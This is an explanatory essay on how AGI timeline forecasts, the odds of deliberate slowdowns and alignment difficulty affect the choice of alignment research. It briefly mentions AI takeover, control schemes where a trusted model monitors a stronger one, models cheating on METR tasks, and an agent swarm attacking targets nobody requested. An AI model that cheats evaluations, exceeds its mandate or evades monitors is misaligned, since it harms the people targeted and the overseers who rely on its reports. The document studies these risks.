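# How AGI Timelines, the Chance of a Pause and Technical Difficulty Bear on the Choice of Alignment Research

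## Three estimates and the decision they inform

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Failures become more dangerous as the systems become more capable. A chatbot that ignores an instruction is a nuisance, but a system that runs a company's computers or designs its next AI could do great harm by pursuing something nobody asked for. Many in the field worry most about takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Leading AI companies are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and alignment researchers want their results in use before it arrives.

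Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, which makes it hard to decide which alignment research to do or fund. The choice depends on estimates of three things: when that will happen, whether anyone will deliberately slow AI development, and how hard alignment is. A researcher with a few years to work on alignment can help companies train their current models better, study how those models work internally, test them for bad behaviour, or build theory that may take a decade to become useful. Theory is unlikely to be ready in time if AGI comes soon and development never slows. It is much more promising if governments pause development for several years, and it may be unnecessary if today's methods turn out to be good enough.

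### Research sorted by time to pay-off

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that keeping a model under control depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Alignment research helps with all three, but some projects help much sooner than others. A project's time to pay-off is the time before its results can change how AI is built.

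Testing and measurement produce useful results soonest. A team that catches a model cheating can tell the developer within weeks. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) looked for work that could matter within a year and put this kind at the top of the technical list: outside assessments of how fast AI is progressing and how much AI research is now automated, and investigations of incidents and misbehaviour. This work produces evidence that can persuade a company or a government to slow down, but it does not make any model behave better.

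Changes to training come next, since a developer can adopt a better method in its next training run. "Control" methods belong here too. They limit the damage a model can do even if its aims are bad, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model watch a stronger one. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is harder to place. Developers can already use some of its tools, but the larger goal of telling from a model's internals whether it is honest could take many more years.

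The research that takes longest to pay off includes theory about what goals are, how a learning system acquires them and what would guarantee that it stays correctable. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists foundational research with founding a field, finishing a PhD and training promising students as things that can have large benefits, but only after a number of years. Training students matters particularly to funders, because much of their money supports people rather than papers.

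### Timelines, and timelines to what

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. People often quote only the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached it. Ord objects that most listeners who are told "four years" will understand something like three to five, a much narrower range than the forecaster meant. He also thinks wide distributions are the right response to the evidence, because well-informed people disagree so much that nobody can be confident their own judgment is better than the rest.

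The width of a timeline forecast matters most for slow research. In August 2026, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the arrival of advanced AI, published probability distributions for the full automation of coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo's and Brendan Halstead's medians are little more than a year apart, but the dates by which each is 90% sure that coding will be fully automated are almost twenty years apart. Someone planning a one-year project could treat the two forecasts as nearly the same, but the difference matters a great deal to someone planning a decade of theory.

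An AGI timeline also depends on what counts as AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats "AGI" as a loose label for a set of milestones and replaces it with narrower terms for forecasting. The tests below assume that the AI is introduced into the world as it is today.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
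| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, it matches the research judgement of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best; it must also qualify as an AC |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
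| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

These milestones can be far apart in time. An AC writes code quickly, but a company also needs research taste, which in the model means the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The time from AC to SAR depends on how good the AI's research taste already is, and on whether faster coding helps much when the company is short of computing power for experiments. After SAR, the model's simulations diverge even more. In some, AI improves itself to superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power is available. The choice of milestone changes the forecast even over a short period. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues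 (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought a SAR was likely during 2027 but gave only roughly even odds of TED-AI by the end of that year.

Forecasts are less reliable when milestones are loosely worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was almost seventy years earlier than the median date for the full automation of all occupations. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so a good part of that gap must come from the wording.

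A researcher choosing a project wants to know how long the results will remain useful, and none of these milestones quite measures that. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) proposes asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and treating those decisions as spread over years on both sides of any technical threshold. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other candidates, including the point of no return, after which human choices no longer alter the outcome. That point could come well before anyone notices a takeover, or some time after the first SAR if the company that builds it keeps it under control. Forecasters mostly stick to capability milestones, which are easier to forecast, so the researcher has to work out from those how long the results will remain useful.

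### Timelines that leave out pacing

Pacing means any deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, whether companies choose it or governments require it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) brought the word into wide use and explicitly distinguished pacing from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A pause is a stronger form of pacing in which some or all frontier development stops for a time. Pacing could be one company delaying one model by a month or a treaty that lasts ten years, so an estimate of "the chance of pacing" is of little use to a planner unless it specifies a length.

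Many of the best-known timelines leave out pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development. Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Jurkovic gives a median for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". These no-pacing timelines describe how fast the technology could go, which may be faster than the forecasters expect it to go. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post as their forecast. An all-in timeline already allows for the chance that somebody slows things down. A prediction market that pays out on the actual date of an event produces an all-in timeline, because a pause would delay the payout.

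Someone who mistakes a no-pacing median for a plain prediction will expect AI too early and undervalue slow research. Adding a few months for a possible pause to an all-in timeline causes the opposite error, because that timeline already includes the chance of a pause.

A forecast that assumes no pacing can be adjusted to allow for it. In the LessWrong post *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar started from the AI Futures Project's no-pacing distributions and added to each a delay drawn from a professional panel's pooled forecast. This made the median date for TED-AI less than a year later. But the value of a project that would take a medium amount of time to produce results depends on the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the time the work is done, and Oscar thinks allowing for pacing might double that chance and therefore the project's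 value.

"No pacing" can mean two things. The August forecasts assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Oscar reads the November forecasts as assuming no more pacing than in the recent past, which would include whatever caution companies already exercise. Some of the panel's forecasters thought that existing measures might already ensure a month of delay. A month hardly matters to a theorist, but it might matter to someone trying to finish a test before the next model comes out.

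### How much work is left

Technical difficulty, the last of the three estimates, is how much research it will take to make very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend, and how much of that research has to happen in sequence. Money and people can speed up work that divides into parallel pieces, but they help much less when researchers have to answer one question before they can frame the next. If alignment research is like that, only more time will help.

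People who agree that the danger is real differ widely on how much extra time alignment needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and does not believe that the field is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Both could be right, since a risk can fall a long way and still be large, but their views favor different research. On Amodei's view, there is a great deal to gain from developing present methods further on present models. If Lifland is right, that work will not be enough, and research on the remaining problems should already be under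 way.

### Putting the estimates together

The value of a research project can be written as a sum over scenarios, where a scenario fixes an arrival date, an amount of pacing and a level of difficulty:

**value = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × chance that the work is ready in time × good it does if ready)**

Ord's reasoning about whether to write another book shows how the sum works. He reckons that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI, by which he means roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned, a one-in-five chance of coming sooner than that. If *B* is the good the book does when it is in time, then:

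AI within five years: 0.2 × 0 × *B* = 0  
AI later than that: 0.8 × 1 × *B* = 0.8*B*

The book keeps four-fifths of its value, a smaller discount than "it might come too late" suggests. But the calculation includes no other reason against writing the book. Ord points out that direct work on AI safety probably does more good now, while few people are doing it, than it will later. For some choices, this matters more than the risk of finishing late.

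The no-pacing timeline and the chance of pacing together give the probability of each AGI arrival date. Combining these probabilities with the time a project needs to produce useful results gives the chance that the work will be ready. Technical difficulty affects both whether the project can succeed in the time available and how much good its success would do. If alignment is easy, others will probably solve it anyway, and if it is extremely hard, one more good result may not be enough.

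The research group Forethought uses "leverage" to mean how much good an effort does if a particular scenario comes about, leaving aside how likely that scenario is. Leverage therefore combines the last two factors of the formula. For work to prevent takeover, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) divides leverage into how much the work lowers the risk of takeover and how valuable the future is if no takeover happens. People who argue about leverage tend to discuss only the first, although the second may also depend on when AGI arrives.

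An example from tlevin shows how much the leverage term can matter. It compares taking a master's degree in public policy with starting a policy job at once. With a single median date for transformative AI, the two options tie. Replacing the date with a distribution puts the degree slightly ahead, and using the distribution of important decisions puts it further ahead. Then tlevin gives extra weight to early scenarios, because fewer people will be working on the problem in them and their circumstances are easier to foresee, and the job comes out ahead. These weights decide the result but have the least evidence behind them of any factor in the comparison, and tlevin says they are "quite possibly" totally wrong.

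Research can also help without being finished in time. Vladimir Nesov argues on the AI Alignment Forum that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research can be useful, because once AIs can do research, people could hand it to them to continue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. This weakens the case against slow research when timelines are short, but only if the AIs do the work honestly and somebody can check the results. Meeting those two conditions is itself partly an alignment problem.

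The three quantities depend on one another, so we can't just estimate them separately and multiply. Accidents are the clearest link, because they should be more common if alignment is hard and they also seem to make pacing more likely. One of Amodei's two stated reasons for proposing pacing was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Forecasters on the panel that Oscar reports thought longer pacing would need government action, which they considered more likely after an AI-caused catastrophe.

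Oscar argues that if someone estimates the risk with and without major pacing and averages the two by their probabilities, the total will probably be too high. Warnings tend to appear in the most dangerous worlds and lead to pacing, so the worlds that never slow down are somewhat safer than they look. Something similar should hold for research. If worlds where alignment is hard are also more likely to pause, then slow projects get extra time disproportionately in the worlds where they are most needed, and treating difficulty and pacing as independent will undervalue those projects. The argument requires the warning to come early and to be survivable.

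Timelines and pacing affect each other. A later arrival gives governments more time to understand the situation and pass laws, while an earlier one causes more alarm. Oscar expects the first effect to be stronger, and the panel's forecasts fit that, since the members who gave lower odds of a government-mandated delay tended to be those with the shortest timelines. Oscar's conversion nevertheless treats pacing as equally likely on every timeline, which probably adds too much delay to the early scenarios and too little to the late ones. Forecasts can also affect pacing directly. Lifland and colleagues hurried to publish theirs because they thought it made a pause urgent, and if companies or governments act on it, nobody will find out whether the no-pacing dates were right.

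## Models that extrapolate trends in AI progress

The AI Futures Project's no-pacing timelines start from trends. The forecasters pick a measure that rises as AI improves, estimate how fast it is growing, choose the level that would count as the milestone, and extend the trend until it reaches that level. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the calculation fits on one line:

**time to the milestone = doubling time × log2(level at the milestone ÷ level today)**

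The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. Eightfold growth takes three doublings, or eighteen months if each doubling takes six. Forecasters can measure today's level and its recent growth, at least roughly, but they have to choose the milestone level by judgement because no AI has reached it yet.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of reasoning to computing power. She used comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution to estimate how much computation training a transformative AI would take, then estimated when someone could afford it. Her median was around 2050. Her method made little use of what existing AI systems could do, and later forecasters wanted a measure based on those abilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, described the next few years almost month by month,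 with AI taking over coding early in 2027. The forecast behind it relied heavily on the length of the software tasks that AI could complete. In December 2025 the group replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model, which at first used the same measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating an AI by how long a skilled person needs for the hardest tasks it can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them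 to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

The AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Longer tasks usually go worse, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)**

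Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *s* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

A model's time horizon can be much shorter when the required success rate is higher. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Extending the curve through those two points to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. But a company deciding whether to let an AI work unsupervised would want to know its horizon at such high success rates.

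The time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. An AI that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon means even odds across two-hour tasks overall, not on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project. An employee who knows the code would probably finish sooner, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

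### Fast growth and a test that keeps running out

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend. METR (2026) reported that the estimated doubling time for the whole period barely changed, at 196.5 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131. The recent trend therefore depends quite a lot on the choice of tasks. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196.5 days, and almost sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days.

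Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between extrapolating the long trend and the recent one. In mid-January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long trend implied. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that this forecast already looked much too conservative by early March. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

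The 95% confidence interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the new set nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are also expensive to time, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 in version 1.1.

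In November, METR published a new task set with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The trend has therefore continued into much longer tasks, but the lengths of those tasks are less certain because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

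Errors in the time horizon affect the forecast date of a milestone less than errors in the horizon's growth rate do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons and their doubling time while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual workers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. The check could not rule out one bias that might affect the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger workers, their times would understate how long those tasks are.

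*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found a different problem: equal multiples of human time are not equally hard steps for AI. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons therefore took little improvement in ability. This can't explain the growth of the past year, because the leading models were already past that range by then.

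### The AI Futures Model and its weak points

The AI Futures Model puts a trend like METR's inside a simulation of AI research. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The simulation tracks the supply of computing power and human researchers, and AI speeds up research as it takes over more of the work. To predict when the Automated Coder (AC) milestone will be reached, the forecasters need to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires, which they did from time horizons until August 2026.

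In their August update, Lifland and colleagues say this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, and it is unclear whether any finite one does. An AI might complete year-long tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result, yet still be a poor replacement for engineers who have to work out what the company needs. Kokotajlo at first required an 80% horizon of three years. In April he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With the four-month doubling time he estimated then, that change alone brings the milestone more than six months closer.

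The other weakness is that the forecast depends on whether growth is exponential or superexponential. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, while in superexponential growth each takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and an AC is ten doublings away. Exponential growth reaches it in 40 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it takes 26. For a milestone twenty doublings away, the figures are 80 months and 35, and on the faster curve no number of doublings takes more than 40 months. Forecasters who agree on all the data so far can make predictions that differ by years because they disagree about the shape of the curve.

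There is a decent argument that time horizons will eventually grow superexponentially. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, and exponential growth would never reach that point. If such an AI is coming, growth must therefore become superexponential at some point, but past data give little indication of when. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date. Growth has been faster since then, which could be the start of superexponential growth or a one-time increase to a new steady rate.

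Whether a trend is exponential depends on the units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so a trend that looks steady on one scale may be speeding up or slowing down on another. Fithian's flat stretch is an example. Forecasters can still use a trend in an imperfect measure to predict when that measure will reach a given level, but they need to know what level the milestone corresponds to.

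### From coding uplift to a date

In August the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when the AC will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company with an AC would have. Revenue also depends on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and on what it charges them, so it is a rather indirect measure of coding ability.

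They prefer the other addition, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this part grows exponentially, and it needs three numbers. These are Kokotajlo's medians from August 2026:

- uplift today: 2
- doubling time of (uplift − 1): 5 months
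- uplift at which AI counts as an AC: 20

The part due to AI is 2 − 1 = 1 today and has to reach 20 − 1 = 19. Each doubling takes five months, so uplift goes from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and then 17 after twenty months, and it reaches 20 soon after:

doublings needed: log2(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25  
time needed: 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months  
arrival: August 2026 + 21 months = May 2028

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter.

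| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| (Uplift − 1) doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| (Uplift − 1) doubles every 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

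This method's main advantage, shown in the last row, is that the date depends little on the exact uplift chosen for the AC milestone. The full AI Futures Model puts that uplift at 32 in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The milestone itself limits disagreement about the required uplift, because a company that could do without its engineers must be getting many times their output from AI. Forecasters can disagree more about the required time horizon, since one can require a year and another can doubt that any finite length is enough.

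The difficulty now lies in the other two inputs. Kokotajlo's uplift estimate of 2 is a judgement between a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, and Anthropic employees' own estimates, which averaged about 4. The surveys of Anthropic staff suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he chose a longer one, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that growth is slower. METR has a known procedure for measuring time horizons, but nobody yet has one for uplift. AI Futures Project still gives uplift the most weight, because it is clearer what level of uplift an AC requires and because uplift's growth looks closer to exponential.

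Unlike this calculation, the full model has uplift grow faster as AI takes over more kinds of coding task, and the growth of effective compute changes with computing power, staff and automation. The simple version still gives similar dates, and a reader who disagrees with Kokotajlo can use it to see how many months the disagreement moves the date.

### The August forecasts

Each forecaster weighted the three methods, ran the model with his own estimates and then adjusted the result by judgement. Their final no-pacing forecasts for the AC were:

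| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Much of the difference between their late dates comes from how far each man trusts the model. Kokotajlo barely changed its output, moving his date one month earlier and becoming slightly more confident, because time horizons, uplift and revenue had given him nearly the same answer. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had also chosen a later date than the model behind *AI 2027*, which put a slightly stronger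 coding milestone in December 2028. He forecast 2030 for that milestone and still thinks that was the better answer.

So the chance that there is time for a decade of research depends largely on a judgement about how wrong the model could be. A planner can learn little about that chance from extrapolation, because extending the same trend with slightly different growth rates mostly produces dates within a few years of each other.

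The three methods are not fully independent, so they support Kokotajlo's confidence less than they otherwise would. They use different data, but one person chose the inputs for all three, and all three use the same simulation. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did see the result of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift numbers.

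Their medians moved quickly during the year. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. Halstead published his first forecast in August. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the April change partly to new models that kept to the fast recent trend and partly to METR's revised tasks. They also shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. In November the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again.

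A median that moves two years closer in seven months is hard to rely on when choosing a three-year project. The shift suggests that the error in any one median is easily a year or two. It doesn't show that the next revision will also be towards earlier dates, since good forecasters should already have included any change they could foresee.

### Checking the pace against *AI 2027*

The forecasters also extrapolate from *AI 2027*. The scenario contains many dated numbers, so they can compare it with what has happened, estimate how fast events are moving relative to it, and adjust its remaining dates to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, for example, eighteen months of its events take two years. In April they estimated the pace at about 65%. In August their estimates ranged from roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75%,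 at which an AC would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

That is a good record for a detailed scenario, and few forecasts are specific enough to grade like this. But the average combines very different quantities, and coding uplift, which bears most directly on an AC, was far behind the others. AI Futures Project attributes part of the shortfall to the scenario's starting point. The forecasters wrote the scenario before METR published its first uplift study, and they overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. By late 2025, they thought uplift had reached about the level they had assumed for the start of that year. This error makes the later pace hard to grade, but it also means that real uplift had further to rise than the scenario assumed.

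The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. In its account of mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and works hard to acquire computing power. The forecasters concede that this does not seem to have happened. Moving the scenario's events to later dates can't correct this kind of error.

### Whether the measure tracks the milestone

One can accept METR's trend and still doubt that it leads to an AC on the expected date, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, and the horizons projected in *AI 2027* were more than a hundred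 times as long.

If a milestone requires a fixed horizon on real work, starting from a horizon 33 times shorter delays it by about five doublings, or twenty months if each doubling takes four months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If he is right, this would matter more, because dates based on the benchmark would be too early by an amount that keeps growing.

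The exact ratios may be wrong. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and inferred them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Critics have also pointed out that some of the tasks employees gave the AI may have been impossible, which could badly distort an 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no AI could reach 80% success at any length. A few months is also a short time over which to estimate growth.

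Other evidence points the same way, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. A few of METR's November tests depended on judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough, although the best model had come much closer than any could a year earlier. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. Progress may be slower where answers are harder to check.

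This weakens forecasts of the AC less than forecasts of later milestones, because much of coding can be checked by running the code. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to choose good questions and experiments, and METR's trend provides little evidence about that. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but those tests also used tasks with checkable answers.

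Using uplift answers part of Naam's criticism, because uplift describes what AI does for engineers in their actual jobs. But uplift might not keep growing as it has. Halstead thinks AI's reliability and alignment could become the obstacle. Companies would then have models that can write almost any code but can't be trusted to do it properly, and the uplift trend would slow until alignment improved. If so, some alignment research would bring the AC closer, which a researcher who wants more time might want to consider.

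### Deliberate slowdowns

Extrapolating a trend assumes that the conditions under which it was measured will continue, so it gives no probability that anyone will choose to slow down. For most of the years measured, AI companies were building and training as fast as they could afford to. Lifland and colleagues did not explicitly assume that development would go as fast as technically feasible until August. Before that, their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns for other reasons, but some of the forecasters excluded them. Their January and August medians are therefore not perfectly comparable, although nothing suggests that this explains much of the two-year shift.

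The model can still help with thinking about pacing. Its August version explicitly simulates the training of the leading AI model, so the forecasters can reduce the computing power available for AI development and see how much later each milestone arrives. This lets them estimate how a given policy would change the timeline, but predicting whether any government or company will adopt that policy requires other evidence.

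## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up the work of making better AI, each improvement shortens the wait for the next. If a milestone is six years away at the old pace of progress, doubling the pace cuts the wait to three years. If the pace doubles for the first year and doubles again for the second, the wait is two years. The case for very short timelines rests largely on this kind of feedback, but until late 2026 forecasters had little direct evidence of its strength, and their forecasts depended heavily on guesses about it. When AI Futures Project replaced the forecast behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, its dates for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, in significant part because the new model included a smaller speedup from AI in research before that point. Eleven months later, one measurement of that speedup made the group's forecasts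 much earlier.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The measurement is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to the end of October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees studied Anthropic from the inside, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), but they received those models' scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them. Outsiders usually see a model only when the company releases it, which may be months after employees get access, or never.

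METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of new Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Across reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index alone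 therefore can't rule out a very small acceleration.

A single jump could also produce a faster average over one year. Anthropic introduced a new model family, Mythos, during that year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could show one step up at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models make a single jump less plausible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress afterwards also runs at 1.63 times its earlier rate. That would be a smaller acceleration than METR estimates, but still a large one.

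METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They were less sure what had caused the acceleration, though they were confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. They thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

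Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, then, AI speeds up research mainly by helping people work faster, and the stronger feedback that would follow from AI doing the research alone has not begun.

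### What outsiders can't check

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

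Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, which alone allowed a factor anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, but not the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about two, or the reasons for the 80% guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thought it significant that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to the acceleration for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. Readers who trust METR's judgment have good reason to believe these conclusions, but the only evidence other readers have is a noisy benchmark trend.

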